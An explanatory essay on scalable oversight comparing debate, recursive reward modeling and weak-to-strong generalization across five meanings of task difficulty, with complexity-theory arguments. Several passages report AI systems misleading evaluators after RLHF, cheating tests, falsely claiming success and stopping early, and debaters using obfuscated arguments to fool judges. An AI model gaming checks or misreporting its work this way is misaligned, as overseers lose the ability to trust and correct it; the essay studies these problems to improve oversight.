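# Which Notion of Task Difficulty Scalable Oversight Arguments Assume

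## The three proposals and five meanings of "hard"

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably judge alone. The supervisor is the person or weaker model whose judgement supplies the training signal. Debate, recursive reward modeling and weak-to-strong generalization are three proposals that recur in the literature, and all three are meant to work on "hard" or "complex" tasks. But researchers use those words in at least five ways, and an argument that holds for one meaning may fail for another.

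### Why human feedback runs out

Developers steer most language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) calls RLHF very effective when human evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. It gives the example of a model writing a million lines of extremely complicated code, where nobody could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

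Correctness affects the reward in this procedure only through the raters' approval, so a model is rewarded as much for an error that nobody notices as for a right answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the mistakes left after training on human approval will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect of RLHF on two small models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and the other wrote short programs. The team hired 35 evaluators for the reading questions and ten students for the programs, and compared their judgments with known correct answers before and after RLHF. Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points for the programs and by 6.0 or 9.4 points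 for the reading answers, depending on the reward model, while correctness barely changed. With a reward model built for the reading task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards. The programming model had learned, among other things, to write faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of.

These tasks were hard to judge because the evaluators were short of time. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 3,700 words, and evaluators had three minutes. The reference answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so the questions were well within human ability. Lack of time is a problem for anyone who pays for ratings by the hour, but it differs from the problem of judging the million lines of code, and the experiment is weak evidence about that problem.

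Larger models still show this pattern. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that AI systems in spring 2026 oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. This is one researcher's experience, but developers have found similar behavior in their own tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic and OpenAI showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

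### The three proposals

Debate is a zero-sum training game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates it with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge sees only a single line of objection and reply, ending at a statement the judge can assess, rather than every consideration for and against each place. The proposal rests on the premise that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question, and support the premise with an analogy from complexity theory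 in which debate can solve every problem in a very large class called PSPACE.

In recursive reward modeling, as described in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), people first train an agent on their own feedback. That agent then helps them judge a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. For a system that writes novels, the assistants might summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow each character's development, so the user doesn't have to read every draft in full. Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They don't specify whether "easier" means less labour, fewer insights, or something closer to the formal notions of computer science.

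Weak-to-strong generalization trains a strong model on the flawed labels of a weaker, unaided supervisor, in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor instead of copying its mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested this with small language models standing in for human supervisors and found that the strong models consistently outperformed their supervisors, though by widely varying margins. They assume that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge, so the supervisor only has to draw it out. They contrast this approach with scalable oversight in the narrower sense, which tries to improve human judgement and usually exploits some special structure in the task. The broader sense covers all three proposals and is convenient here because they address the same problem.

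### Hard to do, hard to judge, and hard for whom

Jan Leike, who worked on both of the last two proposals, restated the problem in his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024). He prefers to ask how to supervise AI on hard tasks for which nobody has the right answers available, rather than how to supervise an agent smarter than its supervisor. He called the two questions equivalent "in some sense", but they are only loosely equivalent. People need a very capable agent when a task is hard to do, whereas supervision becomes difficult when the result is hard to evaluate. One of Leike's examples is checking whether a human came to harm at any point in a long record of an agent's actions, which may take patience more than intelligence.

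Irving and colleagues distinguish doing a task from judging it by sorting tasks into levels. People can do some tasks themselves, such as classifying an image, and a system can learn these by imitation. Other tasks are beyond them but easy to recognise when done well. For example, almost anyone can see whether a robot with unfamiliar joints has landed a backflip, though few people could steer it through one. At the next level, people cannot judge the result even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle. For example, only a player roughly as strong as AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, can judge its moves.

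That last qualification introduces a separate distinction between difficulty in the task and difficulty for a given supervisor. Leike and colleagues do not make this distinction when they list reasons why people may be unable to evaluate an outcome. The domain may be extremely technical (machine code), highly complex (a corporate network, a folded protein), very high-dimensional (the internal activations of a neural network), slow to show effects (a new gene in an existing ecosystem) or otherwise unfamiliar. Most people can't read machine code, but it is routine for a few specialists, so the remedy is to hire one, whereas hiring a specialist would not make the gene's effects on the ecosystem appear sooner.

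### Five definitions

*Computational difficulty* is how fast the computing steps or memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Computer scientists mainly distinguish polynomial growth, such as the square or cube of the input's length, from exponential growth, where each extra digit of input multiplies the work. Three classes of problem matter for the arguments about oversight.

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as testing whether a number is prime. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, however long they take to find. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given the 300 names, a program has to check 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find the names that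 is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Perfect play in Go, with a cap on the number of moves, is in PSPACE because a program can follow one line of play to the end, note the result and reuse the memory for the next, although it would have exponentially many lines to go through.

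Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most researchers believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it, and whether P equals NP was still an open question when Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026. He cautions that P and NP could differ while existing software handles the cases people care about well, or could turn out to be equal through a method too slow to use. This caution applies to any use of the classes outside mathematics. The classes describe how effort grows as inputs get larger, so they don't classify a single task, which has no growth rate.

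*Verification gap* is how much less effort it takes to check an answer than to produce it. For the 300 friends, the gap is enormous. For a bare yes or no, it is often zero, since the only way to check the answer is to work it out again. The gap can also be negative, because a confident false paragraph may take a minute to write and an afternoon to refute. A large gap helps a supervisor, so this is an odd kind of difficulty, in which "hard" describes only the work of producing the answer.

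*Horizon length* can mean the time it takes to do a task, the time it takes to read through the work, or the time until the results appear. These can differ by orders of magnitude. A novel may take a year to write and two days to read, while a laboratory may insert a gene in a week and wait decades for its effect on an ecosystem. A claim about "long-horizon tasks" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of these times is long.

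*Expertise gap* is the knowledge or skill that the task demands and the supervisor lacks. It is the only one of the five definitions that always requires specifying the supervisor, because the same question may leave a wide gap for one person and none for another.

A *fuzzy task* is one without clear criteria for a good answer, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues contrast such tasks with crisp ones, such as proving a mathematical result, where success is verifiable and experts agree. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to supervise. Hardly anyone could write down exact criteria for whether a photograph contains a bus, yet people can tell at a glance. Fuzziness becomes a problem for supervision when human judgement is also systematically wrong.

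### Five tasks that pull the definitions apart

Real tasks often combine several of these difficulties, which is why it is easy to confuse them. Each of the five examples below involves almost entirely one kind.

In September 2026 Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, an 896-bit (270-digit) number that had stood as a public challenge. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists the two factors, each 135 digits long. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, where a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year. Anyone can check the result with one multiplication, which a laptop does almost instantly. A schoolchild could do it by hand, though the roughly 18,000 single-digit products would be tedious. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, points out that 2048-bit numbers remain out of reach of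 conventional computers, so the effort of factoring still grows with the size of the number, and 896 bits is small enough to be feasible.

Irving and colleagues also use the problem of counting the primes below a given number, and put the best known method at roughly the square root of that number in steps. For the same 896-bit number, that is about 2⁴⁴⁸ steps, a 135-digit figure. The largest count that David Baugh and Kim Walisch had announced by 2022 went up to 10²⁹, a 97-bit number. The answer for the 896-bit number would fit on four lines of print, but it would be of little use to a lone checker, who has no obvious way to confirm a bare total except to count again. Fortnow notes in an earlier post, Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), that nobody knows whether problems of counting solutions can be solved in polynomial time.

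As an example of horizon length, suppose an office wants to know whether an AI agent made any unapproved payment in the past month. If the agent's log grows by a page a minute, day and night, it reaches 43,200 pages in 30 days. No single page is difficult to check, but a clerk who needs two minutes a page and works eight hours a day would take 180 working days to finish.

A graduate chemistry question put to a layperson is the reverse case, since it is only a few lines long but hard for them to understand. Tasks like this are popular in experiments because an expert can supply the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues recommend tasks that are easy for a specialist to supervise and hard for a non-specialist, so that researchers can measure how much a method helps the non-specialist.

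For the remaining task, the same authors ask what it would take to produce an overall safety assessment, meaning an estimate of the probability that a new AI system is not covertly pursuing goals of its own. In one illustration, the evidence is ten research papers. Each looks reassuring, and together they seem decisive if treated as independent. If all ten share an unnoticed assumption, the risk is much higher than it appears. Competent people can read everything and still disagree about how far the papers depend on one another and how much evidence any of them provides about behaviour outside the laboratory.

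| Task | Computational difficulty | Verification gap | Time to read through | Expertise gap for a layperson | Fuzzy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the primes below an 896-bit number | **Extreme**: about 2⁴⁴⁸ steps | Small for a lone checker | Minutes | Small | No |
| Factoring an 896-bit number | High but affordable: about 30 GPU-years | **Extreme**: one multiplication checks it | Minutes | Small, for checking | No |
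| Auditing a month of an agent's work for unapproved payments | Low | About zero for "all clear"; large for a fault with a page number | **Extreme**: about 180 working days | Small | No |
| A graduate chemistry question put to a layperson | Low | Small for a bare answer | Minutes | **Extreme** | No |
| Judging whether a body of evidence shows a model to be safe | Low | Unclear, with no agreed answer to check against | Days | Large, but specialists disagree too | **Extreme** |

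The table gives reading time because, for the two number problems, machine time would only repeat the computation column. In the audit, the gap depends on the verdict. To confirm that nothing went wrong, the supervisor must read the whole log, whereas a report of a bad payment on page 31,207 takes a minute to confirm. The safety assessment is a less pure example than the others because its results also arrive late. The decisive evidence may come from what the system does after release, when a mistake could already have caused harm.

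### The substitution test

We can test each proposal by replacing "hard" in its premise with each of the five definitions in turn, then checking whether the premise is still believable and the conclusion still follows. A proposal may pass under one definition, fail under another, and pass under a third only with an extra, unstated assumption.

Ordinary RLHF serves as a trial run for the five meanings. Its premise is that people can tell good output from bad, and its conclusion is that training on their verdicts produces good output. If "hard" means computationally difficult, whether the premise holds depends almost entirely on the verification gap. People can supervise a system that factors large numbers, since they can check its answers by multiplying, but they have no way to grade one that counts primes. If the output takes a long time to read, the premise fails for evaluators in a hurry,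 as it did for those in Wen and colleagues' study, and an employer can restore it by paying for more hours, until the hours cost more than the work is worth. If the task requires expertise, the premise fails for a layperson but holds for a chemist. It holds without any help for a fuzzy task such as spotting the bus. It fails for the safety assessment, and more time or a better-qualified supervisor might not fix that.

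## Hard as costly to compute: the original case for debate

Ordinary human feedback cannot train a system to count very large sets of primes, because a person can check the total only by counting again. Debate adds a competing system that does its own count and is rewarded for exposing a wrong one. In theory, this lets a judge with little computing power settle questions that would take the judge far too long to work out alone. This original argument for debate rests on a theorem about computational difficulty.

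### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues fix the number of statements in advance and suggest that the judge pick the winner by which agent said the most useful true thing. The two agents may give the same opening answer. The game is zero-sum, and each agent is trained to win as often as it can.

Each agent chooses which answer to defend, so one that expects to lose with a false answer can give the true one. An agent can also win by exposing a single flaw, however many good points its opponent made. Each agent must therefore be able to defend every claim it makes, but the judge only has to follow the argument about the claim its opponent attacks. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the opening answer, since an agent that has learned to win should open with something it can defend.

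Even if lying is harder than refuting a lie, Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on three other hopes. The first is that both agents tell the truth at equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its strategy alone. The second is that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, gets close to such an equilibrium. The third is that the resulting agents are about as capable as agents trained without safety measures. The argument from complexity theory supports only the first, and only for a judge that is a computer program.

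### From P to PSPACE

To model the game mathematically, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time and returns yes or no. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power. The range of questions the game can answer then depends on how many statements H reads.

If H reads no statements, it must answer the question q by itself, which covers the problems in P. If one agent may submit a statement x, the answer is yes whenever there exists an x that makes H accept, written ∃x H(q, x). This covers the problems in NP. For example, the agent finds the 300 mutual friends and H checks the pairs. Irving and colleagues compare this case to ordinary reinforcement learning, where the model must find a good output and the human only has to recognise it.

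Now suppose an opponent, Bob, can reply to Alice. She chooses x to try to get a yes, and he then chooses y to try to get a no. The answer is yes if Alice has a statement that the judge accepts whatever Bob replies, or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), with ∀ for "for all". For example, an engineer might ask whether a smaller circuit could do the same job as an existing one. Alice submits a smaller circuit. With 100 input wires, there are about 10³⁰ settings, far too many for the judge to test. But if her circuit fails on any of them, Bob can name that setting and the judge can run both circuits on it.

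Each further statement adds another quantifier and another class, and together these classes form the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide any question in PSPACE. If P equals NP, every class with a fixed number of statements equals P, and only debates whose number of statements grows with the question's length could decide anything that a polynomial-time judge can't decide alone.

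The theorem is that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines because it relies on a textbook result that any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a chain of alternating ∃s and ∀s followed by a condition that is quick to check. Alice picks the values for each ∃, Bob picks them for each ∀, and the judge checks the condition at the end. Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true.

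The textbook result rests on repeated halving. A program with polynomial memory may run for exponentially many steps, but a snapshot of its memory is always short. Alice claims that the program ends in a certain state and writes down the snapshot from halfway through. If her claim is false, at least one half contains an error, and Bob picks out such a half. They repeat this on the disputed half until a single step remains, and the judge checks that step. A run of a billion steps takes about 30 halvings.

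Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to check a long simulation, but note that it works only if the simulation is deterministic. If every step involves random noise, a dishonest agent can choose noise values that look plausible at each step but together produce a very improbable result.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) traces the idea of powerful provers competing before a polynomial-time verifier to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues. Irving and colleagues later proposed using such a contest as a training signal.

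### Counting the primes below 16

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting primes. In a small version of their example, Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In each round she has to say how her total divides between the lower and upper halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes.

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Her split | True split | Bob picks |
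|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

After four rounds Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that it is 3 × 5, and she loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, such as by claiming five primes below 8, but Bob would then have picked the lower half. Her two numbers have to add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. If she had said six, she could have given the true count in every round and ended with a true claim about a single number, whichever halves Bob picked. The judge only has to check four sums and test whether one number is prime, without knowing how many primes there are below 16.

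Doubling the range adds one round. For a number 896 bits long, the judge would check at most 896 sums and test one number, instead of taking about 2⁴⁴⁸ steps to count alone. The verification gap on this problem is almost zero for a lone checker but enormous for a judge who can rely on an honest opponent, so its size depends on the help available to the checker as well as on the question.

The protocol spares the judge the counting by leaving all of it to the debaters. Alice has to know the right total before she can open with it, and Bob has to know the true counts to be sure of picking the false half. Nobody can yet count the primes below an 896-bit number, so no existing agents could play that version properly.

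### What the theorem assumes

The theorem gives the debaters unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that an honest agent in the 2018 protocol may have to simulate a system for exponentially many steps. When the agents' computation is limited, a liar may also produce an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that the honest side cannot locate. In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They conclude that supervision need not limit a model, even if its capacity and training do.

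The judge has to answer the final question correctly. In the example above, if the judge thinks 15 is prime, Alice wins with a false total, and the earlier rounds can't correct that mistake. Human judges also suffer from belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already think. Irving and colleagues worry that a debate may depend on a premise that both agents accept but the judge doesn't.

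Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, or training people to judge better, but they leave it to experiments to determine whether people are good enough judges. The counting example is also unusually easy to judge because its parts are simply added together. Irving and colleagues doubt that zooming in the same way gives the right result when a judgement has to combine different kinds of evidence less mechanically.

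Wrong verdicts can do even more damage when they serve as a training signal. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study agents that must infer the judge's standard from verdicts on a series of questions. For any number d above 1, they construct a problem on which the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes if every verdict is correct. If some verdicts are wrong, every learner makes on the order of d mistakes for each wrong verdict. In ordinary learning from labels, each wrong label adds only about one mistake in the long run. They also construct cases in which opposing agents never learn the right answers, although cooperating agents would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Because these cases are deliberately awkward, they don't establish how often the problem arises in real training, but they do show that training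 may never find a winning strategy for the honest side even when one exists.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note that the single-agent alternatives to debate in complexity theory need an exact mathematical definition of the task. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time judge can check answers to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted agent, but the theorem fails if the standard is a person's judgement, which one can consult but not write down as code. Debate still works in that case, because the judge only has to answer the question on which the competing agents end up disagreeing. Since human judgement is the standard in most tasks that need oversight, this is a better argument for debate than the size of PSPACE.

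The judge also needs evidence that neither agent can fake. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is pointless if the judge never sees the coin. In their experiments with images, an agent may choose which pixel to reveal but cannot change its colour. Neither agent could fake the evidence about 15, because the judge can do the division. For a question about an agent's past payments, the judge would need a copy of the log that neither debater could have edited.

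If debaters can only reveal evidence, a debate can reach the wrong answer even when all the evidence is true. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model a debate in which each agent reveals one true fact per round to a judge who can take in only a limited number. The debate reaches the true answer if that answer depends on no more facts than there are rounds, because the honest agent can then reveal all of them alone. If the answer depends on even one more fact, the error can be as large as possible.

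Suppose a judge must decide whether an odd number of switches in a row of eight are on. After seven rounds, the honest agent has shown seven switches and the other agent may have shown only irrelevant facts, so the judge still has a 50% chance of being wrong. Under the rules of Irving and colleagues, Alice would instead have to claim "odd" or "even" for each half of the row, and three halvings would narrow the dispute to one switch. Kovařík and Carey think that such broader claims, which an opponent can hold the speaker to, are probably critical to debate's success.

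### Hard for a computer or hard for a person

Irving and colleagues also use a human-centred idea of difficulty when they sort tasks by whether people can do them, judge them or neither. They compare tasks people can do to P and tasks people can judge to NP. For tasks people can neither do nor judge, they imagine a system that points out flaws in its own answers, then flaws in those criticisms, and so on until a person can decide.

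The comparison is helpful as an illustration but doesn't hold in detail. A Go champion may be able to judge a move that baffles a novice, though the complexity of Go is the same for both. Multiplying one million-digit number by another takes polynomial time, but nobody could do it by hand, since the school method requires a trillion single-digit products. Conversely, people recognise faces without being able to write down how they do it. The theorem is about a program facing larger and larger inputs, whereas the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie concerns a particular judge, often a person, and must hold in the human-centred sense for debate to be useful.

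Go is hard in both senses. A novice who cannot judge AlphaZero's moves can still let two copies of it play to the end and count the score. The rules of Go guarantee that this final check is easy, but nothing guarantees that a debate in ordinary language will end at something the judge understands. Irving and colleagues discuss a proof thousands of pages long, where the agents narrow their dispute to one inference full of unfamiliar terms. A judge might still check the logic of that inference mechanically. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this unsettling, and leave open whether people can do it reliably.

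Lechner and colleagues object more fundamentally that computation is probably the wrong way to describe AI's advantage over people. They expect the advantage to come mostly from facts about the world that an AI has learned and people have not. No physical machine is likely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as everything in NP), let alone of PSPACE-hard ones. They say that AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, seems to do so because it has probably learned which cases nature tends to produce. Even the early image experiments of Irving and colleagues tested superior knowledge rather than superior computation, because the debaters had a picture that the judge couldn't see.

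This is a good reason not to read "debate reaches PSPACE" as a forecast of what AI will do. Computation still matters, though, because an AI system that can do a year of routine calculation in an afternoon has a large computational advantage over its supervisor even if every problem it solves is in P. For that more modest advantage, the amount of work the judge has to read matters most.

### How much the judge has to read

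Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, answer this question for idealised debates. They define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a yes-or-no question correctly, counting bits of both the input and the debaters' statements. The debaters may write as much as they like, and the judge chooses each bit to read based on the bits read so far.

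The upper limit comes from a procedure called cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of simple logic gates can compute the answer. Alice claims that the answer is no and writes down the output of every gate. If she is wrong, either the output she wrote for the final gate is yes, or at least one gate has an output that doesn't follow from its inputs. Bob points to that gate. The judge reads only Bob's pointer, the gate's output and its two inputs, which is at most log(s) + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates.

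The logarithm is to base 2, since the paper converts log(n) + 3 into 8n and a binary pointer to one of s gates takes log₂(s) bits. For a circuit with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) gates, the pointer has 20 bits, so the judge reads at most 23 bits of a transcript more than a million bits long. Alice loses if Bob points to an AND gate for which she has written inputs of 1 and 1 and an output of 0.

The same method works on the judge's calculations. In a debate about a PSPACE problem, Alice can write out every step the polynomial-time judge would have carried out, and Bob can point to a faulty one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the questions a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant multiple of log n for an input of n bits, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. These are the problems a program can solve in polynomial space if it may also consult a text of polynomial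 length that is the same for all inputs of a given length.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs to read around 20 bits of a million-bit input, whatever the complexity of the problem. This figure leaves out the constant. If the original judge's calculation needed a circuit of n³ gates, with n equal to 2²⁰, the formula would give 3 × 20 + 3, or 63 bits. That is still tiny, and there is little room for improvement. For a question that depends on every bit of the input, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) bits, because with fewer, some positions can't be reached by any sequence of choices. Letting the judge pick positions at random and err up to a third of the time saves at most about three bits.

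These results make debate more attractive for computations that are long but made of simple steps, where the judge's time is the scarce resource. However, the results are stated in bits, which are a poor measure of human effort. The judge in the proof looks up one gate in an agreed table, whereas a person judging an argument about a contract might have to interpret a whole clause at the equivalent point, and nobody can write down the circuit for that interpretation. The proof also still assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The open problems Brown-Cohen and colleagues list are debaters with limited computing power, judges whose workings the debaters cannot inspect, and debates between real language models.

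### Recursive reward modeling and weak-to-strong generalization

Leike and colleagues borrow the same chain of quantifiers for recursive reward modeling. They compare a user evaluating an agent's behaviour x unaided to ∃x φ(x), where φ is the user's verdict. When an assistant contributes y to the evaluation, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), and each further level of assistance adds a quantifier.

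The comparison works only if the assistant looks for faults. In debate, ∀ stands for an opponent who will find the most damaging reply if there is one. An assistant that only adds something useful, such as a plot summary of a novel, corresponds to a second ∃. Two ∃s in a row amount to one ∃ over a longer statement, which leaves the problem in NP. Recursive reward modeling can produce an assistant that looks for faults, because users can reward it for finding errors. But users must be able to tell when it has missed one, and there may be no rival to point this out.

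*Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a 2020 Alignment Forum post, argues that recursive reward modeling, which needs no opponent, can in principle solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE. The user asks what a long computation has in its memory at step i. The answer follows from a few answers about step i − 1, which the model supplies, and so on back to the start. Even an exponentially large step number takes little space to write down, so each question stays short.

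The same post puts basic debate at PSPACE and a version with cross-examination at NEXP, which is at least as large as EXP. This ranking is little help in choosing a method, because it assumes perfectly trained models and a user who never makes mistakes, and because in the recursive scheme a correct answer may depend on an exponentially long chain of earlier ones. If difficulty means computational difficulty, the case for recursive reward modeling therefore holds about as well as the case for debate, under similarly unrealistic conditions.

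Weak-to-strong generalization involves no claim about complexity classes. In Irving and colleagues' scheme, training on the supervisor's own answers corresponds to P, because a model that fits those answers can improve on them only by removing unsystematic errors. Burns and colleagues nevertheless found that strong models trained this way outperformed their supervisors. The two claims are compatible because the complexity argument leaves out what a model knows before this training, and weak-to-strong generalization depends on that prior knowledge.

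If "hard" means requiring a lot of computation, the model's prior knowledge may not be enough. No model has stored the number of primes below an 896-bit number, so a supervisor can't elicit it. A supervisor could label small cases correctly, such as the six primes below 16, and hope that the model applies a general counting method to larger ones. That might work for totals the model is able to compute. But the supervisor couldn't tell a correct large total from a wrong one, and weak-to-strong generalization has no opposing debater like Bob to point out the mistake.

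## Hard to produce but easier to check: the case for recursive reward modeling

Recursive reward modeling assumes that judging work is often easier than doing it. It uses AI assistants, rather than an opposing debater, to help people find mistakes and to extend the range of work they can judge. It suits tasks that are hard in the sense of having a large verification gap, meaning that a good answer takes far more effort to produce than to check.

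### From one agent to the next

Leike and colleagues begin with ordinary reward modeling, the method behind RLHF, in which the user only has to judge the outcome. In Go, for example, the user can see who won, and the training algorithm works out which moves contributed to the result. People can therefore train an agent to do something they couldn't demonstrate themselves.

This first agent, A₁, helps the user judge A₂ on a harder task, A₂ helps with A₃, and in general Aₖ₋₁ helps train Aₖ. An assistant might summarise large amounts of data, supply background information, interpret the internals of the agent being trained, or solve a smaller problem the user has split off.

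In the fantasy novel example, Leike and colleagues consider each assistant's job, such as summarising the plot or checking the grammar, strictly simpler than writing the book, because it involves one aspect of the novel and much less text. They say most educated people could do it. The user also trains the assistants with reward modeling, which means judging their output. A grammar correction takes seconds to judge, but judging a plot summary requires knowing the plot, so for a long book the user may need help with that too.

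Their other example is an agent that runs a series of experiments and writes a research paper. A second agent reviews the paper, checking that the first agent ran the experiments correctly and reported them accurately, and that the paper is clear, interesting and novel. Leike and colleagues argue that writing an excellent paper takes expertise, brilliance and hard work, whereas peer reviewers assess papers routinely. However, the reviewing agent's job is beyond most educated people, and part of it may be harder than the author's, because a reviewer has to know an old result to object when an author unknowingly repeats it.

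As the chain grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and gives more general directions. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which managers judge only their direct reports, with help from other teams.

### Four readings of "easier"

Leike and colleagues' Assumption 2 is that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". They leave open whether "easier" means less labour, less effort, fewer insights or lower computational complexity, and these readings would commit them to quite different claims.

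If "easier" means taking fewer hours of labour, a novel that takes a year to write and two days to read is easier to evaluate than to produce. Saving those hours helps only if the evaluation is correct. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were quick, and with one of the reward models they accepted most of the wrong answers. The assumption therefore has to be about the hours needed for a reliable evaluation. People must also have enough time to do all the evaluations. Jan Leike's essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) gives a figure of about 50,000 comparisons for the human feedback used to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. If each comparison had required reading two novels, the reading would have taken 200,000 days.

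Effort can include money, equipment and concentration as well as time. Leike's essay points out that shoppers can easily compare smartphones but would need an expensive laboratory to check that a food supplement contains what is on its label. A regulator with a laboratory can do this. On this reading, Assumption 2 is incomplete unless it specifies who does the checking and with what resources.

A claim about insights is more ambitious because it implies that people can recognise good ideas they would never have had, and so can train agents to surpass them. Leike and colleagues mention move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in a match and which no human would have recommended. A spectator needs no insight to see that AlphaGo won the game, but would have needed a great deal to judge the move when it was played. How much easier the move is to check than to produce therefore depends on whether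 the supervisor can wait for the result.

On the complexity reading, the work of producing an answer grows much faster than the work of checking it as tasks get larger. This would suit a method meant to keep working as AI improves, because a saving of hours on today's tasks might disappear on harder ones. But the reading applies only to families of tasks whose size and checking procedure someone can define, so it doesn't cover writing novels.

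Leike and colleagues give several reasons why evaluation can be hard, which affect these readings differently. Evaluating machine code or work in an unfamiliar domain requires knowledge that most users lack. Evaluating a corporate network or the internal activations of a neural network may mainly require more time than anyone has. An assistant could help with all of these by translating, tracing or summarising. When the effects are delayed, as with a new gene in an ecosystem, the assistant can only predict them, and the user has to judge the prediction without seeing the result.

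### What the comparison with NP supports

Leike and colleagues compare ordinary reward modeling to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Their example is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks for a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. Suppose there are 30 towns, with roads between some pairs. A round trip could visit the towns in about 4.4 × 10³⁰ different orders. Known methods are faster than trying every order, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the number of towns. To check a proposed trip, the user only has to confirm that it includes every town once and that the 30 roads it uses exist.

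Leike and colleagues cite the common belief that P and NP differ as support for Assumption 2. The support is limited, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. If P and NP differ, some of these problems are harder to solve than to check. That doesn't show that writing a novel or a research paper is like solving one of them, and there is no known polynomial-time procedure for judging whether a novel is good. Applying the comparison outside mathematics means assuming the easy checking it is meant to support.

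They also observe that almost every formal statement mathematicians care about needs only finitely many alternating quantifiers, and infer that the recursive method could cover a very wide range of tasks. But in the comparison with NP, each quantifier ranges only over answers of limited length, while many mathematical statements are about all whole numbers, which no user could check case by case.

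### Yes-or-no questions

Leike and colleagues accept that Assumption 2 fails when the outcome contains very little information, such as a yes or no answer. They propose to fix this by also asking for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

In the 30-town example, an agent that says a round trip exists can give the trip as its explanation. If it says none exists, no known kind of explanation is always short enough to check quickly. Code review has the same imbalance. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) describes an assistant that points to a line of code and an input on which that line does the wrong thing. The user can easily confirm such a bug, but cannot confirm as quickly that the assistant has found them all.

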